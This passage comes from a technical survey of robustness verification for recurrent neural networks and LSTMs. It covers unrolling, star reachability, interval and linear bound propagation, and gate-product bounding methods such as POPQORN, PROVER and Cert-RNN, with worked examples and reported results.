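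The equations of motion show where violations become possible. Pushing left at every step, starting upright and at rest, moves the pendulum left as fast as the rules allow. The next table gives the first step at which this run passes each limit, with the solving times for input on demand:

| Limit | In radians | First step past the limit | Angle at that step | Time one step earlier | Time at that step |
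|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π/70 | 0.045 | 3 | −0.046 | 0.253 s | 0.125 s |
| π/50 | 0.063 | 4 | −0.079 | 6.092 s | 0.182 s |
| π/30 | 0.105 | 5 | −0.123 | 5.359 s | 0.293 s |
| π/10 | 0.314 | 8 | −0.334 | 31.93 s | 0.689 s |

For all four limits, the solving time drops at the first step where a violation is possible. The controller evidently keeps pushing left, and the solver finds that run quickly.

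Whether the solver finishes early depends on the order in which it tries the combinations. With input on start, it needed over 200 seconds for the π/70 limit at steps 7 and 8, and 693 seconds for the π/10 limit at step 8. Times for true properties can also fall from one step to the next, as from 74 seconds at step 6 to 54 at step 7 for the π/10 limit.

Akintunde and colleagues conclude that the tool "scales well with the number of steps". The refutation times support this better than the proof times do. For the π/10 limit with input on demand, proof time rose from 0.06 seconds at two steps to 32 seconds at seven, a factor of about 500.

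The proofs are also weak evidence about the controller. Before the steps in the table, no sequence of pushes of size 1 can carry the pendulum past the limit, so the property would be true for any controller with the same two actions, even one that chose at random. The property is also one-sided, so a pendulum that falls to the right satisfies it. The counterexamples are more informative because they show a fault in this particular controller.

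### Pushing sets forward instead

Another exact method follows the set of all possible hidden states from one step to the next. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) represent these sets as stars. A star has a centre c, direction vectors v_1, …, v_m and a list of linear constraints. It contains every point c + α_1v_1 + … + α_mv_m whose coefficients α satisfy the constraints.

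Stars suit the recurrent update because most of it is easy to compute exactly. Multiplying a star by W_h multiplies its centre and directions and leaves its constraints unchanged. Adding the set of possible inputs means adding the two centres and pooling the directions and constraints. The result contains every sum of a possible hidden state and a possible input. This is exact when the input can vary independently of the hidden state, as in a perturbed recording. For the pendulum it would be an over-approximation, because the controller's past actions affect its next reading.

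The ReLU is the difficult part. If a coordinate is positive throughout a star, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if it is negative throughout, the ReLU sets it to zero. If the coordinate can have either sign, the method splits the star in two. One part contains the points where the coordinate is at least zero, and the other contains the points where it was negative, with the coordinate now set to zero.

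For the running total from earlier, h_t = max(0, h_{t−1} + x_t), the number of sets doubles at every step if every input lies between −1 and 2. After one step, the sum lies between −1 and 2, which splits into the interval from 0 to 2 and the single point 0. At the next step, the interval leads to sums between −1 and 4, and the point leads to sums between −1 and 2. Both split again, giving four sets. By step 20 there are more than a million sets, although their union is just the interval from 0 to 40. The method keeps them separate because each corresponds to a different pattern of active and inactive steps.

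In general, a network with m hidden units and p outputs can produce up to 2^(Tm+p) stars at step T. Tran and colleagues measured the actual number on a small speaker-recognition network, for 25 inputs whose entries could each move by 0.01 at every step. For ten of the inputs there was still only one star after 20 steps. The worst input behaved very differently:

| Steps | Stars | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
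| 5 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 34 | 1.21 |
| 15 | 377 | 19.17 |
| 20 | 4,181 | 377.53 |

These counts are all Fibonacci numbers, and they correspond to growth of about 62% per step. This is slower than doubling but still exponential.

On the same network, exact star reachability was about ten times as fast as RNSVerify on average at 20 steps. The average star time was about 25 seconds, but two of the 25 inputs accounted for 87% of the total time, so the speed-up for a typical input could be different. When a property is false, RNSVerify returns one counterexample, while star reachability returns all of them because the stars' constraints still refer to the original inputs.

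Tran and colleagues describe their method as avoiding unrolling, and it does avoid building the large network, but its stars still keep track of the inputs from earlier steps. Each step adds new coefficients for its inputs, so with 40 readings per frame, a star at step 20 has 800 coefficients.

### Giving up exactness to avoid the split

The over-approximate version never splits a star. Suppose the input z to a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The method introduces a new coefficient for the output y and requires only that

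y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

When y is plotted against z, these three lines enclose a triangle that contains the ReLU's graph. If z ranges from −1 to 2, the triangle allows any y from 0 to 2/3 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. There is now one star per step, but it contains states that the network can't reach. If the star overlaps the unsafe region, the verifier returns "unknown" and gives no counterexample.

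This removes the exponential number of sets, but each star still gains variables and constraints at every step, which enlarges the linear programs needed to compute l and u accurately. A setting called the relaxation factor replaces some of these accurate bounds with quick estimates. For a network with two recurrent layers of four units each, the version with accurate bounds proved 21 of 25 inputs robust at 20 steps and took an average of 509 seconds. With only quick estimates, it proved 12 and took 0.43 seconds.

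### Step T+1

A proof for step T does not cover step T+1, because its constraints include neither the next frame nor the network's response to it. For the π/50 limit, for example, the pendulum property was true at step 3 and false at step 4.

In the star results, the answer can also change back as the number of steps grows. For one of the 25 inputs, the network was robust at 5 steps, not robust at 10, robust at 15 and not robust at 20. A user who needs several horizons therefore has to check each one, or use the variable-length option in NNV, the tool that includes the star method. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes that option's range as bounded, so it has a last step too.

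A check of the first n steps can sometimes cover every horizon. For controllers without memory, Akintunde and colleagues showed in 2018 that if step n+1 adds no states beyond those reachable within n steps, no later step does either. For a recurrent controller, the comparison of states would have to include the hidden state as well as the pendulum's angle and speed. With either kind of controller, the reachable set may keep growing for ever, and the search for such an n then never ends.

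## How bounds on the hidden state widen with every step

Unrolling and exact star reachability keep every case separate, so the computation they require can grow exponentially with the horizon. Bound propagation keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each hidden unit at each step, computed from earlier bounds. It is much faster, but the gap between the bounds tends to grow with each step until they are too wide to prove anything. How soon that happens depends partly on the network and partly on how much information the method discards.

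### One linear unit

Consider a single unit with no activation function, h_t = a h_{t−1} + b x_t, whose input may move by ε in either direction at every step. Multiplying an interval by a number multiplies its width by the number's absolute value, and adding two intervals adds their widths. If w_t is the width of the interval for h_t, then

w_t = |a| w_{t−1} + 2|b|ε.

A known initial state means that w_0 = 0, so w_1 = 2|b|ε, w_2 = 2|b|ε(1 + |a|), and in general

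w_t = 2|b|ε(1 + |a| + |a|² + … + |a|^(t−1)).

Write A for |a| and B for 2|b|ε, the width that each new input adds. The sum then has three cases:

| Recurrent weight | Width after t steps | Over many steps |
|---|---|---|
| A < 1 | B(1 − A^t)/(1 − A) | levels off at B/(1 − A) |
| A = 1 | Bt | grows in proportion to t |
| A > 1 | B(A^t − 1)/(A − 1) | grows exponentially |

Small differences in the weight matter a great deal over long horizons. With b = 1 and ε = 0.01, the widths are:

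| Steps | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 23.3 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 2,756 |

The interval is no wider than the range of final states an attacker can reach. The attacker reaches the top by setting every input to the end of its range that raises the final state, and the bottom by setting every input to the opposite end. Xie and Alanwar prove that intervals are exact for any single linear unit, even if the weight a is known only to lie in a range. They stay exact when a ReLU or a tanh is added, because both functions are increasing and so map the ends of one interval to the ends of the next. Neither function has a slope above 1, so neither can widen the interval.

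### Sensitivity and method error

With several units, each step of the interval rule multiplies the vector of interval radii by |W_h| and adds the radii due to the new input. The radius of an interval is half its width, and |W_h| is the matrix W_h with every entry replaced by its absolute value.

As in the earlier absolute-value example, this rule can overestimate the width because separate intervals don't show how the units vary together. If an input raises two units and the next step subtracts one from the other, much of the input's effect cancels, but the rule still adds the widths of the two intervals.

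*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that separates the width due to the network's own sensitivity from any excess added by the method. For a stack of linear layers with weights W_1 to W_L and a vector ε of input radii, the smallest box around the true outputs has radii |W_L ⋯ W_1|ε, which reflect only the network's sensitivity. Intervals computed layer by layer have radii |W_L| ⋯ |W_1|ε, which can be larger because taking absolute values before multiplying prevents terms of opposite sign from cancelling. In a linear recurrent network, the input at step s passes through T − s copies of W_h before reaching the final state, so the matrices to compare are |W_h^(T−s) W_x| and |W_h|^(T−s) |W_x|.

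The two can differ enormously. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two hidden units, u and v, and one input x that starts from zero and varies between −ε and ε:

- new u = 0.6(u + v) + 0.5x
- new v = 0.6(v − u) + 0.5x

If we plot the state (u, v) as a point in the plane, each step turns it by 45 degrees and multiplies its distance from the origin by about 0.85, before adding the input. The network therefore forgets old inputs, and its true range levels off. An interval for each unit amounts to an upright box, however, and a box turned by 45 degrees only fits inside a larger upright box. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. Here it multiplies the radius by 1.2 at every step, giving 2.5ε(1.2^t − 1) after t steps. The table compares this with the true radius for u, in multiples of ε:

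| Steps | Interval radius | True radius | True ÷ interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 100% |
| 5 | 3.72 | 1.72 | 46% |
| 10 | 12.98 | 2.51 | 19% |
| 20 | 93.3 | 2.92 | 3% |
| 50 | 22,749 | 3.03 | 0.01% |

Mao and colleagues call the ratio in the last column tightness and prove that it falls exponentially with the number of layers in deep linear networks with random initial weights. Their layers have independent weights, whereas a recurrent network reuses one matrix, but the effect is similar. For example, if a 64 × 64 matrix of independent normal random numbers is scaled so that its eigenvalues have size at most about 1, repeated multiplication by it barely changes the typical size of a vector. But interval widths are multiplied by the matrix of absolute values, which has an eigenvalue of about 6.4, so they grow more than sixfold at every step.

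An activation such as tanh limits how wide the intervals can grow, since its output always lies between −1 and 1. But an interval that has grown to that full range would hold for any tanh network, so it gives no information about the particular one being verified.

Interval bounds are exact for a linear network whose weights are all non-negative, because no terms can cancel. Mao and colleagues show that the bounds can also be exact when weights have mixed signs, but only in restrictive patterns. If two d × d layers have no zero weights and their bounds are exact, at most 2d − 1 of the d² signs in their product can be chosen freely. For d = 64, that is 127 out of 4,096. Training a network to have good interval bounds pushes it towards such patterns, which makes it easier to certify but usually less accurate.

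### A network whose output is always zero

Hosseini and colleagues give a small network in which every bit of width is method error. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1 and free to change at every step. The update is

- y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- z_t = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z_{t−1}), with z_0 = 0.

The output z is always 0. Since the inputs are never negative, y₂ is x₁ + x₂. If x₂ is at least x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = −2x₁, and otherwise y₁ − y₂ = −x₁ − x₂. In both cases the difference is at most 0, so nothing is added to z.

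Interval propagation misses this. It bounds y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, and therefore y₁ − y₂ between −2 and 1. The difference could reach 1 only if y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0 at once, but y₁ = 1 only when x₂ = 1, and then y₂ is at least 1. Because the method does not track this dependence, its upper bound on z grows by 1 at every step, giving 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Linear bounds do better because they express each unit as a formula in the inputs instead of a pair of numbers. The value entering the first ReLU, x₂ − x₁, lies between −1 and 1, so the upper line of the triangle relaxation already described for stars gives

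y₁ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2.

The second ReLU needs no approximation, because its input is never negative. Subtracting gives

y₁ − y₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 − x₁ − x₂ = ½ − (3/2)x₁ − ½x₂.

The right-hand side is largest when both inputs are 0, so y₁ − y₂ is at most ½ and z_1 is at most ½. The upper line for the ReLU that produces z_1 reaches its highest value, ½, at the same inputs. At the second step, the bound is therefore ½ + ½ = 1, and every later step adds another ½:

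| Step | True z | Interval bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Suppose the property is that z never exceeds 2. It holds at every step, but interval bounds can certify it only up to step 2 and linear bounds only up to step 4. Although the linear bounds are tighter, they still grow without limit.

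The bounds here grow by the same recursion as the width of a single unit, with the method's error in place of the perturbation. The approximation adds ½ at each step, and z_{t−1} has weight 1, so earlier errors carry forward in full. If the weight were 0.5, z would still always be 0, but the interval bounds would be 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, always below 2. With a weight of 1.2, intervals would certify the property only at step 1, and linear bounds up to step 3.

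Hosseini and colleagues found the same limit with a controller for a simulated lunar lander. Bound propagation alone settled all three of their queries at steps 1 and 2, one at step 3, and none from step 4 to step 10.

### Linear bounds for a plain recurrent network

POPQORN, the method of Ko and colleagues, applies linear bounds to recurrent classifiers with any of the usual activations. It extends CROWN, a method for feed-forward networks introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). (For LSTMs, POPQORN bounds products of gates with planes instead of lines.)

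Let v be the weighted sum that enters an activation function, known as the pre-activation, and suppose we already know that it lies between l and u. POPQORN needs one line above the activation and one below it over that interval. For a ReLU whose interval includes zero, CROWN usually takes the upper line of the triangle, and its lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1. For tanh, the choice depends on the interval:

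| Interval | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely positive | a tangent | joins the endpoints |
| Entirely negative | joins the endpoints | a tangent |
| Includes zero | through the left endpoint, touching the curve further right | through the right endpoint, touching the curve further left |

If no such tangent exists within an interval that includes zero, the line joining the endpoints takes its place.

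A linear bound can be looser than an interval bound at some points. For v between −1 and 2, the upper line for tanh has a slope of about 0.82 and reaches 1.69 at v = 2, although tanh never exceeds 1. The line is still useful because it keeps the dependence on v, which allows later terms to cancel.

POPQORN then works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound on the score F_j of class j, it does the following:

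1. It writes F_j as a weighted sum of the hidden units at step T. Units with a positive weight get their upper line and units with a negative weight get their lower line. For example, an upper bound on 2h₁ − 3h₂ needs the largest possible h₁ and the smallest possible h₂.
2. It replaces each pre-activation by its definition, W_h h_{T−1} + W_x x_T + b, and collects terms. The result is a linear formula in the last input and the hidden units at step T − 1.
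3. It chooses lines for the units at step T − 1 according to the signs of their new coefficients, and continues back to the initial state.

What remains is a linear formula in the T inputs. The lower bound works the same way with the two kinds of line exchanged.

This procedure is exact for a network with no activation functions, because it multiplies the weight matrices together before taking any absolute values. It would find the true range of the rotating network above at every horizon. In a nonlinear network, all the looseness in the bound on a single score comes from the lines used to bound the activation functions.

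Finding l and u takes more work. For step 1, they follow directly from the initial state and the allowed inputs. For each later step, POPQORN runs a backward pass from that step's pre-activations, using the lines it has already found for the earlier steps. A horizon of four steps requires substitutions through 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 layers, and a horizon of 14 requires 105. The computation CROWN needs for m layers of n units is likewise proportional to m²n³, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the work. Interval propagation does the same amount of work at every step.

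### The closed-form bound

The last step is to find the inputs that make the linear formula largest. Suppose the formula multiplies the two entries of a frame by 3 and −4. If each entry can change by up to ε (an ℓ∞ limit), the formula can increase by at most 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. An ℓ2 limit of ε allows an increase of 5ε, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. An ℓ1 limit allows 4ε, because the largest increase comes from changing only the entry multiplied by −4. In general, the largest increase under an ℓp limit is ε times the ℓq norm of the coefficients, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm.

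Let Λ_k be the row of coefficients on the pre-activations at step k, after multiplication by the slopes of the chosen lines. Let Δ_k hold the offsets of those lines, and let x̄_k be the clean input. The upper bound on F_j is the sum of five terms:

| Term | Source | Number of summands |
|---|---|---|
| Λ_1 W_h h_0 | initial hidden state | 1 |
| Σ Λ_k W_x x̄_k | clean inputs | T |
| Σ ε‖Λ_k W_x‖_q | worst perturbation of each input | T |
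| Σ Λ_k(b + Δ_k) | biases and line offsets | T |
| b_F | output bias | 1 |

Ko and colleagues can't solve this formula for ε directly, because ε also affects l and u, which affect every slope and offset. So they use binary search and recompute all the bounds for each ε they try.

Their test also discards information at the end, because it compares separate bounds for each class. Suppose the correct class scores h and another class scores h − 1, where h lies between 0 and 5. The correct class's lower bound is 0 and the other's upper bound is 4, so the test fails, although the correct class always leads by 1. The CROWN paper avoids this by bounding the difference between the two scores in a single backward pass.

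### What grows with the horizon

The three sums in the table gain a term with every step. The perturbation term can only grow as terms are added, while the other two sums may have terms of either sign. How fast the perturbation term grows depends on the coefficients Λ_k, which satisfy

Λ_{k−1} = (Λ_k W_h) ⊙ (slopes of the lines at step k − 1).

For one unit with recurrent weight a and a constant slope s, the coefficient is multiplied by a·s for each step further back. The perturbation term is then a geometric sum. As before, it levels off if |a·s| is below 1, grows in proportion to T if |a·s| equals 1, and grows exponentially if |a·s| is larger. A unit with a = 1.1 and s = 0.5 has |a·s| = 0.55, so the lines give older inputs smaller coefficients. If the unit's ReLU is always active, its slope is 1, so a·s = 1.1 and the sum grows exponentially.

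Relaxation error enters the bounds directly through the offsets. At v = 0, the ReLU's upper line is −ul/(u − l) above the true value. This gap is 0.05 for an interval from −0.1 to 0.1, and 0.5 for one from −1 to 1. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, there is no gap. Lin and Hong (2026) report in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* that linear methods often fail to certify robust inputs when many pre-activation intervals include zero.

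A loose interval early in the sequence does the most harm because later intervals depend on it, whereas one at step T affects only the final bound. Loose bounds at step 1 give loose lines at step 1, which widen the intervals at step 2 and so loosen the lines there. With wider intervals, some ReLUs that could only be active may appear to have two possible states, which adds new gaps.

The error may also grow as the network carries it forward, depending on the weight on the previous state. In the example above, where the weight on z_{t−1} is 1.2, the error of 0.5 made at step 1 contributes 0.5 × 1.2⁹, or about 2.6, to the bound at step 10, while the error made at step 10 contributes only 0.5. With a weight of 0.5, the step-1 error contributes less than 0.001 at step 10, and recent errors contribute the most.

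### Certified radii at 4, 7 and 14 steps

Ko and colleagues' digit classifiers show how the looseness grows in practice. The earlier figures were for 32 hidden units and the ℓ2 norm. These are the average radii per frame for plain networks with 64 hidden units, in all three norms:

| Norm | Steps | Certified radius | Attack radius | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4 | 0.0219 | 0.2957 | 14 |
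| ℓ∞ | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2660 | 20 |
| ℓ∞ | 14 | 0.0087 | 0.3267 | 38 |
| ℓ2 | 4 | 0.2487 | 1.7072 | 7 |
| ℓ2 | 7 | 0.1113 | 1.1454 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 14 | 0.0526 | 0.9278 | 18 |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 1.3199 | 6.9347 | 5 |
| ℓ1 | 7 | 0.4499 | 3.4262 | 8 |
| ℓ1 | 14 | 0.1578 | 2.1149 | 13 |

The ℓ∞ rows are the easiest to interpret, because the limit on each pixel means the same thing however many frames the digit is cut into. From 4 steps to 14, the certified radius fell by 60%, while the attack needed slightly larger changes to succeed. As with the 32-unit networks, this suggests that the bounds became looser.

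The ratio of attack radius to certified radius rose by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 in all three norms. This ratio may overstate how loose the certificate is, since a stronger attack might succeed at a smaller radius. At 14 steps, the smallest harmful ℓ∞ change averages somewhere between 0.0087 and 0.3267.

Making the network wider had much less effect. With four steps, the ℓ∞ ratio was 13 for 32 hidden units, 14 for 64 and 15 for 128. Certified and attack radii both rose with width.

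The study also included CLEVER, which uses sampled gradients to estimate the smallest harmful perturbation but does not prove that smaller ones are harmless. Its estimates were mostly closer to the attack radii than the certificates were. For ℓ1 perturbations at 14 steps, however, the average estimate was 2.60 and the average successful attack was 2.11, so on at least some inputs the estimate was larger than a successful attack.

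The certificates for plain networks took little computing time. Ko and colleagues finished all their experiments except those on LSTMs in about 10 hours on one graphics processor.

### Longer sequences

Xie and Alanwar tested intervals and linear bounds over much longer distances, on film-review classifiers with two recurrent layers of width 64. They perturbed a single word and measured how the certified radius changed with the word's distance from the end of the text. The results depended strongly on the type of network.

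When interval bounds were used on LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM), the median certified radius fell within 16 steps to at most 0.00012 of its value for the last word. From 128 steps on, the method certified nothing. On a typical review, the effect of a small change to the hidden state shrank over time in the networks themselves, but the interval calculation widened the bounds by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.3 per word.

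For Mamba, a state-space model whose multiplying factors are never negative, the certified radius grew with distance, reaching 10 to 18 times its last-word value at 1,024 steps. Interval bounds still lost a lot of precision within each step. On Mamba and two similar model types, they overstated the loss of margin by a factor of 508 to 178,000 compared with a gradient estimate. But this factor stayed about the same when the text before the review grew from 256 to 4,096 words, so the error didn't compound over time. Training with interval bounds reduced the factor to about 2.

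Linear bounds avoided the collapse on the gated networks. At a distance of 64 steps, CROWN's certified radius was still at least a tenth of its last-word radius on every review tested, whereas interval bounds certified none of the reviews. On one set of networks, each CROWN bound took 160 to 181 seconds to compute.

CROWN-IBP, a combination that needs less computation, uses intervals for all the intermediate bounds and linear bounds only in the final backward pass. It also certified nothing at 64 steps, because the intervals were by then too wide for the linear bounds built on them to be useful. On Mamba and the two similar models, it certified fewer reviews under synonym substitutions than plain intervals did (9–48% against 38.5–59%).

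## Bounding the gates of an LSTM: a speech classifier

In a plain recurrent network, every activation function has a single input, so a line above it and a line below it are enough. An LSTM also multiplies uncertain quantities together, three times per unit at every step:

| Product | Form | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| f_t × c_{t−1} | sigmoid times a value | how much of the old cell state remains |
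| i_t × g_t | sigmoid times tanh | what the step adds to the cell state |
| o_t × tanh(c_t) | sigmoid times tanh | how much of the cell state passes to the hidden state |

An LSTM with 64 units that reads 15 frames contains 64 × 15 × 3 = 2,880 of these products, and a verifier has to bound every one from above and below.

### A plane above and a plane below

Let x and y be the numbers that enter the product σ(x) tanh(y). Plotted above the (x, y) plane, the product forms a curved surface. The verifier has already computed an interval for x and one for y, so it needs only the part of the surface above a rectangle. It replaces that part with two planes:

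A_L x + B_L y + C_L ≤ σ(x) tanh(y) ≤ A_U x + B_U y + C_U for every (x, y) in the rectangle.

Ko and colleagues introduced such planes in POPQORN. The planes replace the lines in the backward substitution already described, so each product now leads back to two earlier quantities instead of one. For example, the plane for f_t × c_{t−1} has one coefficient for the forget gate's pre-activation and another for the old cell state.

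A simpler method bounds each factor separately and then bounds the product of the two results. This is looser, as a small case shows. Let x and y both lie between −1 and 1, so that the sigmoid lies between 0.269 and 0.731 and the tanh between −0.762 and 0.762. The separate method has two stages:

1. The sigmoid differs from ½ by at most 0.231, so the product differs from ½ tanh(y) by at most 0.231 × 0.762 = 0.176.
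2. The line 0.762y, which joins the endpoints of the tanh curve, differs from tanh(y) by at most 0.082. Half of that is 0.041.

The product therefore lies within 0.176 + 0.041 = 0.217 of the plane 0.381y. The surface's actual distance from that plane is never more than 0.182, so the separate method leaves a gap about a fifth wider than necessary. This is because it adds the largest errors of the two stages, although the stage 1 error is largest when y is −1 or 1 and the stage 2 error when y is about −0.53 or 0.53.

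Plain intervals do worse still because they discard the product's dependence on y. They bound the product between −0.557 and 0.557, which is its exact range, but they allow any value in that range even at y = 0, where the product is always 0.

### Finding the planes

POPQORN searches for the best planes for these surfaces by gradient descent, adjusting the coefficients in small steps, because no formula gives them. It repeats the search for every product. On a server with 16 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues needed about four hours to certify 1,000 inputs to LSTMs with four frames, and a day for LSTMs with 14 frames.

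Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that this search is slow and comes with no guarantee of reaching the best planes. Their own verifier, PROVER, finds a lower plane in three steps:

1. It picks 100 random points in the rectangle and computes the height of the surface at each.
2. A linear program finds the plane that stays below the surface at all 100 points with the smallest total gap.
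3. The plane may still rise above the surface between the points, so PROVER computes the largest violation exactly and lowers the plane by that amount.

Step 3 relies on Fermat's theorem, by which a smooth function can have a maximum or minimum inside a region only where its slopes are zero. The largest violation therefore occurs at a corner of the rectangle, at a point on an edge where the slope along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both slopes are zero. For σ(x) tanh(y), finding these points requires solving quadratic equations on the edges and one quartic equation in the interior. For σ(x)y, only the edges and corners matter, because any interior point with zero slopes is a saddle.

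The edge y = 1, where the surface σ(x)y reduces to σ(x), shows how the correction works for an upper plane. Suppose x runs from 0 to 2 and the samples are at 0, 1 and 2. The linear program may return the line 0.5 + 0.231x, which passes through the first two sampled heights and above the third. Between 0 and 1 the sigmoid rises above this line. The gap is largest where the slopes match, σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) = 0.231, which gives x = 0.56. The line is 0.007 too low there, so raising it by 0.007 makes it a valid upper bound along the whole edge.

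With more samples, PROVER's planes approach those with the smallest average gap. But the closest fit to each surface may not give the best bound on the network's margin. PROVER's optimised version computes five lower planes and five upper planes for each product, sampling from the whole rectangle and from four triangles within it. Every plane is valid over the whole rectangle, and so is any weighted average of the lower planes or of the upper planes. Gradient descent searches for the weights that give the highest lower bound on the margin. If it stops early, the bound may be too loose to certify the input, but it is still valid. In a one-cell example, the closest-fitting planes prove only that the margin is at least −0.11, and the weighted planes raise this bound to 0.01, which is enough to certify the cell.

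### Planes by formula: Cert-RNN

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) replaced the search with formulas. It divides the possible rectangles into nine cases by the signs of x and y, and gives equations for the planes in each case. The upper and lower planes are always parallel, because the method represents sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of vectors, each multiplied by its own variable between −1 and 1. Each pair of parallel planes adds one such variable, with a coefficient equal to half the gap between the planes.

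The first experiments used handwritten digits, cut into one to seven frames for LSTMs and two to 14 for plain networks. Du and colleagues perturbed one frame at a time and recorded the smallest certified ℓ∞ radius for each digit. These are the averages for LSTMs with 32 units, including a version of Cert-RNN that bounds each factor separately:

| Frames | POPQORN radius | Cert-RNN radius | Separate factors | POPQORN time (min) | Cert-RNN time (min) | Separate factors (min) |
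|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 0.0132 | 46.8 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.0147 | 0.0176 | 0.0132 | 150 | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 0.0071 | 552 | 29.2 | 7.6 |
| 7 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 0.0031 | 1,523 | 91.0 | 20.8 |

Bounding the factors separately reduced the radius by 29% at one frame and by 45% at seven. Over the same range, Cert-RNN's advantage over POPQORN in radius shrank from 23% to 4%, but Cert-RNN remained about 17 times as fast. On plain recurrent networks, by contrast, Cert-RNN was slower than POPQORN on the digits, but its radii were larger, by a factor of 1.86 in the best-known case (two frames and 32 units).

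Cert-RNN also handled LSTMs on much longer inputs, including film reviews averaging 22 words and web addresses averaging 48 characters. Average running times were 41 hours for the reviews and 164 hours for the addresses. POPQORN took more than 24 hours for a single word, so it was not run in full. All these LSTM certificates cover a change to one word or character at a time. The Cert-RNN paper tested changes to every frame at once only on plain recurrent networks.

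### Truncated prisms

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (November 2025) presents DeepPrism, the most recent of these methods. Two bounding planes and the four vertical walls above the rectangle's edges enclose a rectangular prism with a slanted top and bottom. DeepPrism searches for a prism with a small volume and surface area.

The volume is the area of the rectangle times the gap between the planes at its centre. The surface area is harder to minimise directly, so DeepPrism instead uses the differences in height between the corners of each plane and its centre. A linear program then minimises

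α × (gap at the centre) + (1 − α) × (sum of the corner differences).

The best value of α in a search from 0 to 1 was 0.674.

Solving for the two planes jointly gives the same planes as two separate programs would, because nothing in this objective or its constraints links the upper plane to the lower one. The paper nevertheless presents the joint treatment as its main advance over PROVER, which solves for each plane separately. The volume term is also similar to PROVER's objective. A plane's average height over a rectangle equals its height at the centre, so both methods minimise the average gap, though PROVER estimates it from samples.

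The main difference is the corner term, which favours flatter planes. These have smaller coefficients, so they pass on less of the uncertainty in x and y to the final bound, but they fit the surface more loosely.

### A limit on the cell state

Gates and hidden states have fixed ranges, but the cell state does not. How large it can become depends on the forget gate. Suppose that no forget gate ever exceeds some number f below 1. The input gate lies between 0 and 1 and the cell gate between −1 and 1, so each step adds less than 1 in size:

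|c_t| < f |c_{t−1}| + 1.

Starting from c_0 = 0, this gives |c_1| < 1, then |c_2| < 1 + f, and in general

|c_t| < 1 + f + f² + … + f^(t−1) = (1 − f^t)/(1 − f) < 1/(1 − f).

| Steps | f = 0.9 | f = 0.99 | No bound below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 1,000 |
| Any number | 10 | 100 | none |

The last column gives the bounds that remain if f can be arbitrarily close to 1. The cell state can then actually grow with t, because a unit whose gates all stay near 1 adds almost 1 at every step. The hidden state still stays between −1 and 1, since it is a sigmoid times a tanh.

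If the inputs are bounded, a forget gate always has an upper bound f below 1. The previous hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so the weighted sum that enters the gate can't exceed some number z, which follows from the weights, the bias and the input range. Then f = σ(z), and the limit on the cell state, 1/(1 − f), equals 1 + e^z. This limit is about 10 for z = 2.2 and about 149 for z = 5.

This limit holds for sequences of every length, but it does little to determine which class wins, because a cell state anywhere between −10 and 10 allows tanh(c_t) almost its full range. The limit is more useful for keeping the gap between the planes from continuing to grow. Du and colleagues prove that the gap between parallel planes around a product of two factors is at least half the product of the factors' widths. If a forget gate lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and the old cell state between −10 and 10,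 the smallest possible gap is 0.1 × 20 / 2 = 1. If the old cell state is known to within an interval of width 0.2, it is only 0.01.

### Certifying a recording from its waveform

Ryou and colleagues used PROVER to certify speech classifiers, producing the first certificates of this kind for LSTMs. The perturbation applies to the recorded waveform, so a proof has to cover the signal processing as well as the network.

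They measure the perturbation in decibels relative to the loudest point of the recording. Every 20 decibels corresponds to a factor of ten, so at −80 dB each sample may move by one ten-thousandth of the peak. In a 16-bit recording that uses the full range, that is about three units. At −90 dB it is about one unit, the smallest change the file can store, and at −100 dB it is a third of a unit.

The classifier doesn't read the waveform directly. Standard processing cuts it into short frames, measures the energy of each frame in several frequency bands and takes logarithms. Ryou and colleagues arrange this as four operations:

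1. multiplication by a matrix, which covers the filtering and the Fourier transform
2. squaring each entry
3. multiplication by a second matrix, which adds up the energy in each frequency band
4. taking the logarithm of each entry.

The linear bounds pass through both matrices exactly, but the square and the logarithm each need a line above and a line below. For example, when x is between 1 and 3, x² lies below the line 4x − 3, which joins the endpoints, and above 4x − 4, the tangent at the midpoint.

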